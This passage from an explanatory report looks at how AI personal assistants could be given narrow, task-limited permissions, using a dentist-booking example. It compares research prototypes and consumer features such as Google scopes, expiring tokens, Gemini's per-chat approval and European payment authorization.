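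Some steps in the dentist task are easy to sort by whether the user can undo them. The user can move a calendar entry back or delete a draft to Maya, but can't undo sending the message. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email among their examples of irreversible actions. By that test, the assistant could hold standing permission to draft messages but would need a task grant to send one.

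Searching the mailbox is harder to classify, because little depends on finding the clinic's number but the search may expose years of private mail. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that a task exposes more private information when it draws on a lot of sensitive background. But they describe permissions only for low-stakes, reversible tasks and for critical domains that rely heavily on such background. They don't discuss trivial tasks that require very private data, which make up much of what people ask a personal assistant to do.

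### What consumer services support now

MiniScope, PAuth and AC4A are research prototypes. Zhu and colleagues reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Claude asked the user to approve a fixed set of permissions when connecting a service, and then used them without asking again. Their solver also found six real connectors with more access than they needed. Both assistants have since offered settings for individual actions, but the connection itself stays open.

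Consumer services already offer some of the parts:

| Step | Closest existing feature | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest permission set | Separate Google scopes for reading, sending and editing | No way to limit Gmail to one sender's messages |
| Short-lived credential | Access tokens that expire after about an hour | The assistant can usually renew them without the user |
| Check outside the model | Google's servers enforce scopes | They can't tell whether a permitted call fits the request |
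| Widening on request | Google's advice to ask for calendar access only when a feature needs it | Developers can still ask for everything at the start |
| Ending with the task | Gemini's "Allow for this chat" | It covers actions, and the connection to the account remains |

For programmers, GitHub can issue an app a token that expires after one hour and is limited to named projects and permissions. Large organizations also employ people to set such limits. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns them that an agent without its own managed identity and a narrow role may reach or change more data than they intended.

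Payment approvals come closest to authorizing one exact action. Under European rules, a bank generally has to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and recipient, so an approval for $35 to a taxi company can't be used to pay anyone else. Gmail has no equivalent approval that covers only a particular message to Maya.

A maker could still build a fairly narrow version of the dentist's assistant today, using Google's scopes for editing events and sending mail. It couldn't read old email, so the user would have to find the clinic's number and paste it into the chat.
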